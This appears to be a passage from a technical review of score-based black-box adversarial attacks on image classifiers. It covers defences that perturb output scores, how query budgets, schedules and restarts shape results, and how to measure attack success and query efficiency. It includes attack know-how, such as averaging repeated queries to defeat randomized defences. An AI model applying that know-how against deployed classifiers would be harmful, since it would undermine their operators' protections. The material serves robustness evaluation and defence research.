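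The wider range helped against moderate averaging, reducing attack success at $k = 10$ to 42.5%. At $k = 100$, however, success was 73.2%, almost the same as for the narrower range. According to the paper, enough repeated readings can remove the effect of the randomness, though this requires more queries. Defenders can also monitor query histories for sequences that look like an attack, which Fu and colleagues treat as separate from altering the scores.

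### Gradient Confusion

In October 2026, Javeri and colleagues proposed a deterministic alteration that averaging can't remove. Their Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) sets the returned probabilities so that the slope the attacker infers points away from the true one. It uses the network's Jacobian, which describes how each logit responds to each pixel value.

The ideal output is hard to calculate because the altered probabilities also determine the gradient that the defence is meant to control. GCD therefore uses the original logits' response to approximate that of the altered logits, and solves a constrained optimisation problem. On ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 class scores before rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. If the top class has changed, GCD swaps the probabilities of the new and original top classes to restore the original label.

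With 1,000 queries and an l∞ radius of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on 99.4% of images against an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. GCD reduced this to 30.7%, compared with 43.4% for AAA-sine and 47.3% for Random Logit Scaling. On the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16, GCD reduced success from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA-sine reduced it further, to 26.7%.

Javeri and colleagues prove that, for very small random steps, the probability of a wrong acceptance decision is at least the angle between the true and exposed gradients divided by 180°. For an angle of 50°, this lower bound is about 28%. For larger steps, the lower bound is reduced by a correction that grows with the input dimension, so the theorem may guarantee nothing for Square Attack on a full-size image.

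The measured angles don't fully explain the defence's success. On CIFAR-10, they averaged about 25° to 28°, but even a direction 28° from the true gradient has a cosine of 0.88 with it, far above the 0.2 that can be enough for an attack. AAA's average angle was only 8° to 10°, yet it more than halved Square Attack's success. An attack can get stuck just above a dip in AAA's curve, where the local direction is correct but a longer step that way raises the observed loss. GCD may create similar traps, since the Square attacks that succeeded against it on CIFAR-10 averaged only 11 queries.

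Javeri and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ViT-B/16. One averaged 10 answers per input, while the other used the reversing rule. These are their success rates:

| Defence | Averaging | Reversing | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, sine | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| GCD | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

Ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% against GCD, so the 30.1% result is not GCD's worst case. A deterministic defence returns the same answer each time a query is repeated, so averaging those answers only wastes queries. Neither adaptive attack was designed for GCD, and GCD has not been tested against one that was.

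### What the defences cost

Javeri and colleagues measured how much four of the defences changed the probabilities on 1,000 ImageNet images. They summed the absolute changes across classes, so the maximum distance is 2. The accuracy losses below come from their tests and those in *Random Logit Scaling*, except for DLD, which Fu and colleagues tested.

| Defence | Preserves the label? | Accuracy lost, percentage points | Average change in probabilities |
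|---|---|---|---|
| RND, ν = 0.01 | not always | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.11 |
| AAA, sine | almost always | 0 to 0.3 | 0.28 |
| DLD | yes | 0 | not reported |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | yes | 0 | 0.33 |
| GCD | yes | 0 | 0.58 |

Random Logit Scaling changes the probabilities three times as much as RND in this test, although it caused less distortion than RND on CIFAR-10 in the paper that introduced it. The papers used different datasets and distance measures, so the low distortion doesn't necessarily carry over. On CIFAR-10, scaling the logits by 0.5 to 10 raised the average calibration error from 2.7% to 4.0%, while AAA lowered it to 2.2%.

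DLD can shift the logit margin by up to τ. With only two classes, changing a margin from 5 to 0.30 reduces the top class's confidence from 99.3% to 57%, even though the label stays the same. Fu and colleagues note that a larger τ gives more protection but distorts the scores more.

GCD's average change of 0.58 exceeds the limit of 0.5 that Javeri and colleagues set, possibly because the rescaling and label correction come after the constrained optimisation. GCD also needs the network's gradients and adds about 15% to the time per prediction, whereas DLD and Random Logit Scaling need only the output scores.

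## How large should the query budget be, and what does it change?

The query budget caps the number of queries an attack may make on one input. Queries left over when an attack succeeds early can't be used on another image. With a cap of 10,000, attacking 1,000 images could take ten million queries, but Square Attack averages 73 queries on an undefended ResNet-50, so it needs only about 73,000. Raising the cap adds few queries on such a network. On a robust network, the attack uses the whole cap on many images without succeeding, so doubling the cap can nearly double the total number of queries.

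### What counts towards the budget

Every input sent to the classifier should count toward the budget, including the original image, the generator's probes, repeated readings of a noisy score and queries from every restart. Published counts often omit some of these. Andriushchenko and colleagues report a median of one query on VGG-16, which is possible only if they count the striped starting image as the first query and leave out the original image. Counting the original, as the standard loop does, would make the median two.

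The counter in torchattacks also starts at one with the striped initial image. It omits the checks of the original image and the final result, so a failed run at the default budget of 5,000 sends the classifier 5,003 inputs but records 5,001. Such differences matter only when the counts are tiny. Restarts matter far more because the default budget applies to each one separately, so ten restarts can use about 50,000 queries on one image.

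The generator's own queries reduce the number of iterations. If it spends $q$ queries on each candidate and the attack then tests that candidate, a budget of $n$ queries allows

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{q+1} \right\rfloor$$

iterations after the query on the original. In 2026, Javeri and colleagues used a budget of 1,000. That gives Square Attack 999 iterations, Bandits 333 and NES with 50 probes only 19. A small cap therefore favours attacks with cheap steps, even if an expensive step achieves more.

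### The budgets researchers use

| Source | Cap per image |
|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2019 | 10,000 untargeted; 100,000 (l∞) or 60,000 (l2) targeted |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2025 version | 10,000 untargeted; 100,000 targeted |
| torchattacks, default | 5,000 per restart |
| Tariolle and Yger, 2026 | 15,000 |
| *Random Logit Scaling*, 2026 | 10,000 |
| Fu and colleagues, 2026 | 2,500 (l∞) or 1,500 (l2) |
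| Javeri and colleagues, 2026 | 1,000 |
| Acharya and colleagues, 2026 | 60,000 for Square Attack; 10,000 for other query-based attacks |

The query caps in the 2026 papers differ by a factor of up to 60, and the radius doesn't explain the spread. *Random Logit Scaling*, Fu and colleagues, and Javeri and colleagues all used an l∞ radius of 0.05, but capped queries at 10,000, 2,500 and 1,000 respectively.

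Few papers justify their query budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe 10,000 queries only as standard in the literature. For targeted l2 attacks, they lowered the cap and cut the number of images from 1,000 to 200 because low success rates meant the experiment required a lot of computation.

Zheng and colleagues allow targeted attacks 100,000 queries because, they write, most attacks would fail to produce even one adversarial example with 10,000. That may be true of weaker attacks at their radius of 0.03, but not of targeted attacks in general. Yatsura and colleagues found that Square Attack moved about two thirds of the images to the target class within 5,000 queries at a radius of 0.05 on a ResNet-50.

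### How the budget changes the attack itself

Square Attack halves the area of its squares at set points, which it stretches to fit the planned budget. On a 224-pixel image with first squares covering 5% of it, two plans give these side lengths in pixels:

| Iteration | Planned for 10,000 | Planned for 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 18 |
| 600 | 18 | 9 |
| 1,200 | 13 | 6 |
| Just after 2,000 | 9 | 3 |

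In the last row, a square covers 81 pixels under one plan and 9 under the other. A 10,000-query run stopped at 2,500 queries can therefore have a different success rate from a run planned for 2,500.

AutoAttack's version of Square Attack runs for 5,000 queries but keeps the halving points of a 10,000-query run, according to Yatsura and colleagues. On a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, its first squares cover 80% of the image and its last ones are 4 pixels wide. A schedule rescaled to 5,000 queries would have shrunk the last squares to 2 pixels.

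By default, torchattacks uses the same budget and starting share as AutoAttack, but rescales the schedule. Its code also halves the area nine times instead of eight, with the extra halving at 5% of the budget. In the example above, this makes the squares 6 and 2 pixels wide just after iteration 2,000, rather than 9 and 3. Anyone who reports "Square Attack with 5,000 queries" should therefore name the software and say whether it rescaled the schedule.

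It is unclear whether rescaling the schedule helps when queries are scarce. AutoAttack's schedule beat the original at 500 queries on a robust ImageNet ResNet-50, but it also starts with larger squares, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling.

SimBA has no such schedule, but its step size has to suit the budget. At its usual step size of 0.2, it would reach an l2 radius of 5 after 625 accepted steps, early in a 60,000-query run. For targeted attacks with that budget, Andriushchenko and colleagues searched for a better step size and chose 0.03, which allows about 27,800 accepted steps. An evaluator who raises the query budget without retuning the attack may wrongly conclude that extra queries don't help.

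### Trading radius against queries

A smaller radius makes an attack need more queries, and eventually makes it fail however many it has. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran untargeted Square Attack at two l∞ radii with the same cap of 10,000:

| Network | Average queries, ε = 0.05 | ε = 4/255 | Median, ε = 0.05 | ε = 4/255 | Failures, ε = 0.05 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31 | 424 | 1 | 115 | 0.0% | 0.5% |
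| ResNet-50 | 73 | 652 | 11 | 213 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 197 | 1,013 | 24 | 391 | 0.3% | 5.4% |

Cutting the radius by a factor of 3.2 raises the averages by factors of 5 to 14. Inception-v3 has the smallest increase, but its average excludes images on which the attack fails, and there are many more of these at the smaller radius.

The simple linear model of a greedy attack, in which each query flips the sign of one random value, also shows why the number of queries can grow so much faster than the radius shrinks. If the attack starts from random signs, then after $t$ queries on an image with $d$ values, the loss has fallen on average by a fraction

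$$\varphi = 1 - e^{-t/d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = -d\,\ln(1-\varphi)$$

of the largest fall possible within the ball. That largest fall is proportional to the radius. If an image needs 10% of it at ε = 0.05, it needs 32% at 4/255, which takes 3.6 times as many queries. An image that needs 25% at the larger radius takes 5.5 times as many, and one that needs 30% takes 8.8 times as many. Above 31%, no number of queries is enough, because the smaller ball contains no adversarial example.

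The model can't predict actual query counts because real losses are not linear and squares change many values at once. But it explains why shrinking the ball slows the attack on some images and makes success impossible on others. A larger budget helps only on the images where the attack is slower but can still succeed.

When an attack fails on most images, as even the best ones in BlackboxBench did at 1/255, we can't tell from the query count alone how many of those failures would become successes with more queries. A white-box attack can help, since any adversarial example it finds inside the perturbation ball on one of these images proves that the black-box attack missed one.

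### What targeted attacks cost

Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared targeted l∞ attacks on Inception-v3, at ε = 0.05 with up to 100,000 queries:

| Attack | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 7.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| SignHunter | 1.1% | 8,814 | 5,481 |
| Parsimonious | 0.0% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| CMA-ES | 0.0% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| Square Attack | 0.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |

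For targeted attacks, Square Attack's average query count is 23 times its untargeted average of 197, and its median is about 119 times its untargeted median. Bandits would have looked far worse under the untargeted cap of 10,000 queries, failing on most images, because its median successful attack took more than 18,000. SignHunter's results are less certain than the rest because they come from only 100 images.

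The ranking changes under the l2 norm. In targeted attacks with 60,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 33.5% of images, SimBA on 25.5% and Bandits on 24.5%. In untargeted attacks on the same network and at the same radius, Square Attack had the lowest failure rate of the three and SimBA the highest by far. Square Attack was tested on 200 images, which gives its failure rate a standard error of about 3 points, so its higher failure rate in the targeted test is suggestive but not conclusive.

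The choice of target class also affects how many queries a targeted attack needs. Andriushchenko and colleagues drew each target at random, while Zheng and colleagues used the class whose logit ranked in the middle for the original image. A random draw sometimes picks a class whose logit is already close to the highest, which makes the attack easier. A targeted budget therefore needs a stated rule for choosing the target.

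### Hard images and hard networks

Zheng and colleagues sorted 1,000 ImageNet images by the number of queries each attack needed on a ResNet-50, and found some images on which every attack either failed or needed many queries. In two-dimensional plots of the classifier's decision regions, these hard images lay far from any class boundary, while the easy ones lay close to several. These plots are weak evidence, but the finding makes sense because an attack has to reduce a larger margin on an image further from the boundary.

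Query counts varied widely even among images of the same class, so a handful of images could easily be much harder or easier to attack than average. But when Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 images, each with one image per class, every attack's overall success rate and average query count barely changed from set to set. A set of that size gives stable results for testing a budget.

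Image size seems to matter too. Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet images to between 32 and 400 pixels per side and found that attacks failed more often on the small ones. They explain that an attacker with fewer dimensions to search may have to move further to reach the decision boundary. Another possible reason is that networks misclassify many heavily shrunken images before any attack, and the success rate excludes those. The remaining images may be unusually easy to recognise, and so harder to attack at any size.

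To compare networks, Zheng and colleagues divided each attack's average query count by its success rate. For example, an average of 600 queries with 60% success gives 1,000. By this measure, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T were the hardest targets for most attacks, but Inception-v3 was about as hard, or harder, for Bandits, AdvFlow and Parsimonious. The ratio depends on the query cap, however, because a higher cap can raise both the average query count and the success rate.

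A budget that suits one network may be too small for another. In Fu and colleagues' tests without a defence, 2,500 queries were enough for Square Attack to fool WideResNet-50 on nearly every image, but a larger budget might have let it fool MaxViT-T on noticeably more images.

The query cap can also change how defences compare. Zheng and colleagues tested targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. Against adversarially trained networks, the attacks succeeded much less often, but those that succeeded needed about as many queries as on an undefended network. RND's input noise raised the number of queries but reduced success only slightly. With a much smaller cap, many of the slower attacks on RND would have counted as failures, and RND would have looked much stronger.

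### Success curves and the first 200 queries

A success curve plots the share of images an attack has succeeded on against the number of queries used per image. The curve never falls, and its height at the query budget is the attack success rate. A steep start means the attack succeeds on easy images within a few queries. If the curve is still rising at the budget, more queries would probably raise the success rate.

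One attack can have the higher success rate at a small query budget and another at a large one, so the choice of cap can decide which looks better. Meunier and colleagues published two evolutionary attacks with this pattern on Inception-v3. One chooses the colours of fixed tiles from a discrete set, and the other, based on CMA-ES, treats them as continuous values. The discrete attack fooled the classifier on about 49% of images within 20 queries, while the continuous one needed 259 to reach about the same share. A benchmark with a cap of 100 would therefore favour the discrete attack, but by 10,000 queries the continuous attack was ahead, at 99.2% against 97.7%.

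Below about 200 queries, the starting image and the first few candidates largely determine the result. With 50 probes per step, NES can test only three candidates within that budget. BayesAttack (2019) fits a statistical model to the scores received so far and uses it to choose the next query. Andriushchenko and colleagues consider such methods competitive only when queries are scarce. They report that even in this range, Square Attack beat BayesAttack by about 20% on all three of their ImageNet networks.

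The Square Attack paper's comparison with BayesAttack is less controlled than its main comparison, because BayesAttack's inventors supplied their own results, which came from different images. The paper also claims that Square Attack beats Meunier and colleagues' discrete attack at low budgets, but on Inception-v3 the discrete attack has a slightly lower median query count, so the two must be almost level at just over 20 queries.

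Reading success rates off a curve works well for an attack that behaves the same way whatever its query cap. Square Attack's square size depends on the cap. At query 100, its squares are 25 pixels wide in a 10,000-query run but 6 pixels wide in a 200-query run. The curve from the 10,000-query run therefore shows only how that run performs by query 200, and an evaluator has to run Square Attack separately for each planned budget.

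### When restarts beat one long run

An evaluator with $n$ queries per image can spend them on one long run or on $k$ shorter runs with different random choices. Let $F(m)$ be the probability that a run planned for $m$ queries succeeds on a particular image. If the runs are independent, the restarts succeed with probability

$$1 - \big(1 - F(n/k)\big)^k$$

and are the better choice when this exceeds $F(n)$. For example, if a 2,500-query run has a 30% chance of success, four runs have a 76% chance. One run of 10,000 queries is better only if its chance is higher than that.

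This calculation applies to a single image, so using the success rate for a whole dataset can be misleading. A rate of 30% could mean that each run has a 30% chance of succeeding on any image, or that the attack always succeeds on 30% of images and never on the rest, in which case restarts don't help.

Restarts help when an attack makes its progress early and then gets stuck. Once SimBA has used up the l2 radius, for example, a new run with another random order of directions is a better use of the remaining queries. If progress is slow but steady, restarts hurt because each one discards that progress. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that, on images that take Square Attack hundreds of queries, the loss usually falls gradually, with few large drops. One long run should suit such images, at least until the loss stops falling.

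The results from 50 restarts on robust handwritten-digit classifiers don't show that restarting was a better use of the queries than single runs of a million queries, because the two weren't compared.

Over ten runs on 1,000 digit images, accuracy under l∞ attack had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, or about one image. Under an l2 attack on the same network, the standard deviation was 1.4 points, so chance decided the outcome for more images. Restarts may still help when the standard deviation is small. If twenty images each had a 5% chance of being fooled in any one run, the standard deviation would also be about one image, but 50 runs would fool about 18 of them.

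The repeated runs have to differ, but torchattacks fixes the random seed at 0 by default, so calling the attack again on the same batch normally repeats the same run. To get a different run, the evaluator has to change the seed or use the built-in restart setting.

### Choosing and justifying a budget

The right budget depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the goal is to model a realistic attacker, prices, rate limits or the chance of detection should set the cap. At the 2018 price of one commercial classifier, 10,000 queries cost about $24 per image. Fu and colleagues point out that systems that monitor past queries limit how many queries an attacker can make.

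Measuring a classifier's robustness is a different task, because the evaluator wants the lowest accuracy that any attack can reach within the ball. There is no natural cap, and stopping too early makes the classifier look more robust than it is. The following procedure gives a cap that the evaluator can defend:

1. Fix the norm, the radius, the target rule and the list of queries that count. Changing any of them later means choosing the budget again.
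2. Draw at least 200 correctly classified images at random and attack the actual network, including its defence, since an undefended ResNet-50 can make almost any budget look generous.
3. Start with a plausible cap, such as 2,500, and double it until accuracy under attack stops falling by more than a chosen tolerance, such as one point. Run an attack with a budget-dependent schedule afresh at each cap, and retune settings such as SimBA's step size.
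4. Allow for sampling error. If a doubling fools none of 200 images, the true gain could still be about 1.5 points at the 95% confidence level.
5. Run restarts on the surviving images, and compare them with a longer single run that uses the same total number of queries.
6. Check the survivors with a white-box attack if the network's parameters are available. If it fools images that the black-box attack can't, the flat curve reflects a limit of the black-box attack, and a better generator may help more than a larger budget.
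7. Use the chosen cap on the full test set, and publish results for several smaller budgets as well, so that readers can see whether the ranking of attacks or defences depends on the cap.

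## How should success and query efficiency be measured?

Even with a fixed budget, two evaluators can score the same attack runs differently because they count different images. One may report a success rate of 50% and the other 62%, and they may disagree about which of two attacks is faster. In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) surveyed 20 black-box attacks and found that papers on new attacks often leave out comparisons with other leading ones. They therefore worked out when success rates from different papers can be compared.

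### What counts as a success

Zheng and colleagues measure success against the true label, while Fu and colleagues measure it against the classifier's prediction for the original image. If the classifier initially gets an image wrong, the attack counts as a success under the first rule before it has started, and could count as a success under the second by correcting the mistake. Both groups avoid this problem by scoring only images that the classifier initially gets right.

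This exclusion can change a success rate considerably. The normally trained ResNet-50 in BlackboxBench misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet's validation images. If an attack fools the model on half of the others, its success rate is 50% when the misclassified images are excluded and 62% when they are counted as successes.

But leaving out images that the classifier already gets wrong hides its ordinary mistakes. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same benchmark classifies 54.5% of images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the normal one. An attack that fooled half of the correctly classified images on each network would have the same success rate on both, but would leave 38% of all images correct on the normal network and 27% on the adversarially trained one. Andriushchenko and colleagues report attack failures among initially correct images for ImageNet and accuracy over all images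 for handwritten digits.

An untargeted criterion counts all misclassifications equally. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an attack makes the classifier label a dam as a groyne, a similar-looking barrier built out from a shore. That error counts as much as labelling the dam a jellyfish. If some errors matter more than others, the evaluator has to choose target classes or report which wrong classes the attack produced.

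The evaluator must also decide when to check the norm. SimBA is designed to keep its changes small but has no fixed radius, so Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it without one and counted a success only if the final image lay inside the ball. This is fair to SimBA because, apart from clipping, its perturbation only grows, so if its first success lies outside the ball, it had none inside. Checking only the first success would be unfair to an attack such as ZOO, which can shrink its perturbation afterwards.

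Rounding can also push an image out of the ball. The common l∞ radius of 0.05 equals 12.75 brightness steps. If the original pixel values are whole steps and the attacker saves the result as an 8-bit image, a shift of the full radius rounds to 13 steps, which is outside the ball. An evaluator who needs real image files should limit each pixel's shift to 12 steps and query the saved file.

A randomised classifier can label the same input correctly on one query and incorrectly on the next. If an input has a 20% chance of error per query, ten queries produce at least one error 89% of the time. A stricter test is to query the final image again, perhaps 20 times, and count the attack as successful only if more than half of those queries produce errors. The original image should get the same test, since the defender's noise causes some errors there too. Counting a single error as success can still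 be appropriate when an attacker has to get past a filter only once.

### Why averages over successes mislead

Researchers usually average the number of queries over successful attacks only. BlackboxBench does this, as do Andriushchenko and colleagues in their main comparison. Failing on hard images can therefore lower an attack's average and make it look more efficient.

Suppose attack A succeeds on eight of ten images in 100 queries each and fails on the other two. Attack B succeeds on the same eight in 60 queries each and on the other two in 5,000 each.

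| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, budget 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Average over each attack's successes | 100 | 1,048 |
| Average over images that both solve | 100 | 60 |
| Average with each failure charged 10,000 queries | 2,080 | 1,048 |
| Success rate, budget 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| Average over successes, budget 1,000 | 100 | 60 |

B is better on every image, but the usual average makes it look ten times slower. That average also depends on the query budget. With a cap of 1,000 queries, B fails on the two hard images and averages 60 queries. Raising the cap lets B solve them but increases its average to 1,048.

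The same reversal occurs in Andriushchenko and colleagues' untargeted l2 attacks on Inception-v3, which use a radius of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The third and last rows here are calculated from their results.

| Measure | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 35.5% | 7.1% |
| Average over successes | 651 | 1,100 |
| That average divided by the success rate | 1,009 | 1,184 |
| Median over successes | 564 | 385 |
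| Average where SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all succeed | 647 | 352 |
| Median on those images | 552 | 181 |
| Average with each failure charged 10,000 queries | 3,970 | 1,732 |

SimBA has a lower average query count than Square Attack only because it fails on five times as many images. The images that all three attacks solve make up at most 64.5% of the total, since SimBA solves no more than that. If the actual share is close to 64.5%, Square Attack needed about 2,800 queries on average for the other images it solved, which raises its overall average.

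Zheng and colleagues divide the average query count by the success rate when they compare networks, but this doesn't remove the bias, and SimBA still comes out ahead.

Square Attack benefits from the same bias in targeted l2 attacks on this network. Its average over successes is the lowest, at 19,794 queries, against 20,489 for Bandits and 30,576 for SimBA, but it also fails most often. If each failure is counted as the full 60,000 queries, the averages become about 33,300 for Square Attack, 30,200 for Bandits and 38,100 for SimBA. With 200 images, the gap between Square Attack and Bandits could be chance, but these results don't support the lead Square Attack has in the average over successes.

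Using only the images that every attack solves makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out the hard images, which matter most in a robustness test. The result also depends on which attacks are included, because adding a weak third attack can remove many images from the comparison and change the averages of the other two.

### Failures as censored observations

If an attack has not succeeded after $n$ queries, we still know that the run would have needed more than $n$, or could never have succeeded. Statisticians call such an observation censored. In a medical trial, for example, the time until illness is censored for a patient who is still well at the end, because it is known only to be longer than the trial.

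The median can include censored runs without guessing how many queries they would have needed. The evaluator ranks all the images by query count, with failures last, and takes the middle value. SimBA solves 64.5% of the images on Inception-v3, so this median falls at the 78th percentile of its successes and must be at least 564 queries, the median of the successes alone. If an attack solves fewer than half the images, the evaluator can report only that the median exceeds the budget.

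A median says little about hard images. In the small example, B's median would be 60 whether or not it solved the last two.

The success curve shows the whole range. Let $F(q)$ be its height at $q$ queries. The restricted mean summarises the curve up to a budget $n$:

$$R(n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(T_i, n) = \sum_{q=0}^{n-1}\big(1 - F(q)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $T_i$ is the number of queries that image $i$ needs. This is the average with each failure charged at the budget. It equals the area above the success curve, so a lower value is better.

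*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) reports the area under the curve instead. Dividing that area by $n$ gives a number $A$ between 0 and 1, and $R(n) = n(1 - A)$, so the two measures rank attacks identically at a given budget. In the small example, $A$ is 0.79 for attack A and 0.90 for attack B. The paper also gives averages over successes and over all images, and calls the first more useful. That average describes how long a success takes, but only on the images that the particular attack can solve.

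At a budget of 10,000, failures account for 3,550 of the 3,970 queries in SimBA's restricted mean, so it mostly reflects the failure rate. The restricted mean also measures how long images withstand the attack, which can differ from how many queries the attacker makes. SimBA uses up its radius after about a thousand queries in this setting, and an attacker who knew this would stop there instead of making 10,000. The ranking of two attacks can also change with $n$, so the restricted mean should be reported with its budget and the success curve.

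These calculations assume that every failed run used the same budget. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for censored data, can still reconstruct the curve if some runs stopped early for an unrelated reason, such as a computer crash. The estimator uses each run only up to the point where it stopped. But it doesn't work if the evaluator stopped runs because they looked hopeless, since those images are harder than the rest.

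### Bugs, seeds and image samples

A mistake in selecting images can change the results as much as a change to the attack. For example, the original Bandits code omitted a normalisation step. Images that a network recognises even without this step may be unusually easy to recognise and therefore harder to attack, which would explain why Bandits looked weaker than it was.

When Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected the code, the l2 results improved on all three networks:

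| Network | Failures, published | Failures, corrected | Average queries, published | Average queries, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 15.5% | 9.8% | 1,858 | 1,486 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 6.8% | 993 | 939 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 10.2% | 594 | 511 |

The corrected runs used fewer images, but sampling error of about one percentage point can't explain most of these differences. On Inception-v3, Square Attack's failure rate is 2.7 points below the corrected figure for Bandits and 8.4 points below the published one.

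Even the remaining 2.7 points are hard to judge without results for individual images, because the two failure rates don't show how many images both attacks failed on. On 1,000 images, the rates would correspond to 71 failures for Square Attack and 98 for Bandits. If Bandits also failed on all 71 images that Square Attack failed on, 27 images would favour Square Attack and none would favour Bandits, which would be very strong evidence that Square Attack fails less often. If the attacks had no failures in common, 98 images would favour Square Attack and 71 would favour Bandits. A gap at least that large would occur about 4% of the time if the attacks were equally likely to fail.

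The attack's own randomness adds further variation. Over ten runs of l2 Square Attack on the ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues found an average of 638 queries, with a standard deviation of 12. Small differences between single runs are therefore hard to interpret. For example, the averages for the two-peak and single-peak patterns differed by only 34 queries, about two standard deviations of the difference between two runs.

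Query counts can vary much more on a robust network. On the adversarially trained digit classifier under l∞, accuracy hardly changed between runs, but the average query count was 299 with a standard deviation of 47. The attack failed on 87% of the 1,000 images, so each average came from at most about 130 successes, and a few slow ones could change it noticeably. Andriushchenko and colleagues consider query efficiency secondary on such networks, where the main question is how many images an attack can fool.

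The choice of images matters less if the sample is large. In BlackboxBench's check on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, the attacks kept the same relative ranking as in the main results. Zheng and colleagues also give an upper limit on this kind of variation. If each image's result lies between 0 and $M$ and the sample has $C$ independently drawn images, the standard deviation of the average is at most

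$$\frac{M}{2\sqrt{C}}$$

With 1,000 images, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points for a success rate and 158 queries for an average query count capped at 10,000. With 50 images, these limits rise to 7.1 points and 707 queries. The actual standard errors are usually smaller, but small samples still can't reliably rank attacks with similar results.

### Why a failed attack doesn't prove robustness

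An adversarial example proves that the classifier misclassifies an input inside the ball, and anyone can check it with a query. If a search fails, adversarial examples may still exist that a different attack, a larger budget or other random choices would have found. For a deterministic classifier, accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy on the tested images.

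The limit can be very loose. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested post-averaging, a defence that averages the network's outputs over random points around the input, at an l∞ radius of 8/255. On ImageNet, PGD left 76.1% of images correctly classified and Square Attack left 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 88.4% and 15.8%. Because the defence is random, repeated queries on the final images would show how many of these successes were due to chance.

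Square Attack can also miss adversarial examples. At a radius of 16/255, a CIFAR-10 network defended by Logit Squeezing still classified 7.2% of images correctly under Square Attack, compared with 1.7% under PGD with 100 restarts.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded to this problem with AutoAttack. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail:

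| Attack | How it searches | Standard setting |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Gradient steps with automatic step sizes | 100 iterations |
| APGD, targeted | The same, with a rescaled margin loss | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes |
| FAB, targeted | Gradient-based search for a small perturbation that changes the class | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes |
| Square Attack | Random search using scores | One run of 5,000 queries |

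Scoring each image by its worst result across several attacks can reveal many more failures than the best single attack. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 60. The classifier's accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 70% under the second, but only 40% if an image must withstand both to count as correct.

Square Attack is the only one of the four attacks in AutoAttack that doesn't use the gradient, so it can catch failures that affect the other three. In one example from Croce and Hein, a CIFAR-10 network's logits were so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero for almost every pixel, and PGD barely worked. Dividing all the logits by a constant changed no prediction but made PGD far more effective. AutoAttack's rescaled margin loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, or a similar gap in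 the targeted version, so the scale of the logits doesn't affect the loss.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported for all but two classifiers, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

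RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, also allows for the possibility that AutoAttack misses adversarial examples. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covers more than 120 models and lists each one's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known accuracy, the most reliable estimate from any attack. If a stronger attack fools a model on more images, its best known accuracy can fall while its AutoAttack accuracy stays comparable with that of other models.

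*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and uses it on 1,024 validation images per model. The paper also cites a 2019 checklist under which evaluators should use varied attacks, adapt them to the defence and verify that they have converged. AutoAttack provides the variety, but its fixed settings don't adapt to a defence that alters the scores. One Square Attack run of 5,000 queries alone can't show whether a longer run would succeed on more images.

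### What a report should state

A reader needs the following to interpret a result or compare it with another:

- The exact network and its preprocessing, including standardisation, any defence and accuracy without an attack.
- How the evaluator drew the images, how many there were, and whether the success rate leaves out those that the classifier initially got wrong.
- The reference label, whether the attack was targeted, how the evaluator chose the targets, and how ties count.
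- The norm, the radius, when the evaluator checked them, and whether the final image was rounded to whole brightness steps.
- For a randomised classifier, how many repeated queries the final image had to fool.
- The scores that the attacker received, and any surrogate models or training data it used.
- The query budget, which queries count towards it, and whether a limit refers to queries or iterations. Guo and colleagues, for example, capped untargeted SimBA at 10,000 iterations, which can use up to 20,000 queries.
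- The attack's code version, loss, settings and restarts, with the same details for every competing attack.
- The success curve and the success rate at several budgets, along with any average or median and a clear statement of how it treats failures.
- The number of random seeds and the variation between them.
- Which other attacks the evaluator tried, and the accuracy that remains when an image counts as robust only if all of them fail.
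- A file with one row per image and run, giving the outcome, the number of queries and the final distance from the original. Readers can then recalculate the averages, medians and curves, and compare attacks on the same images.
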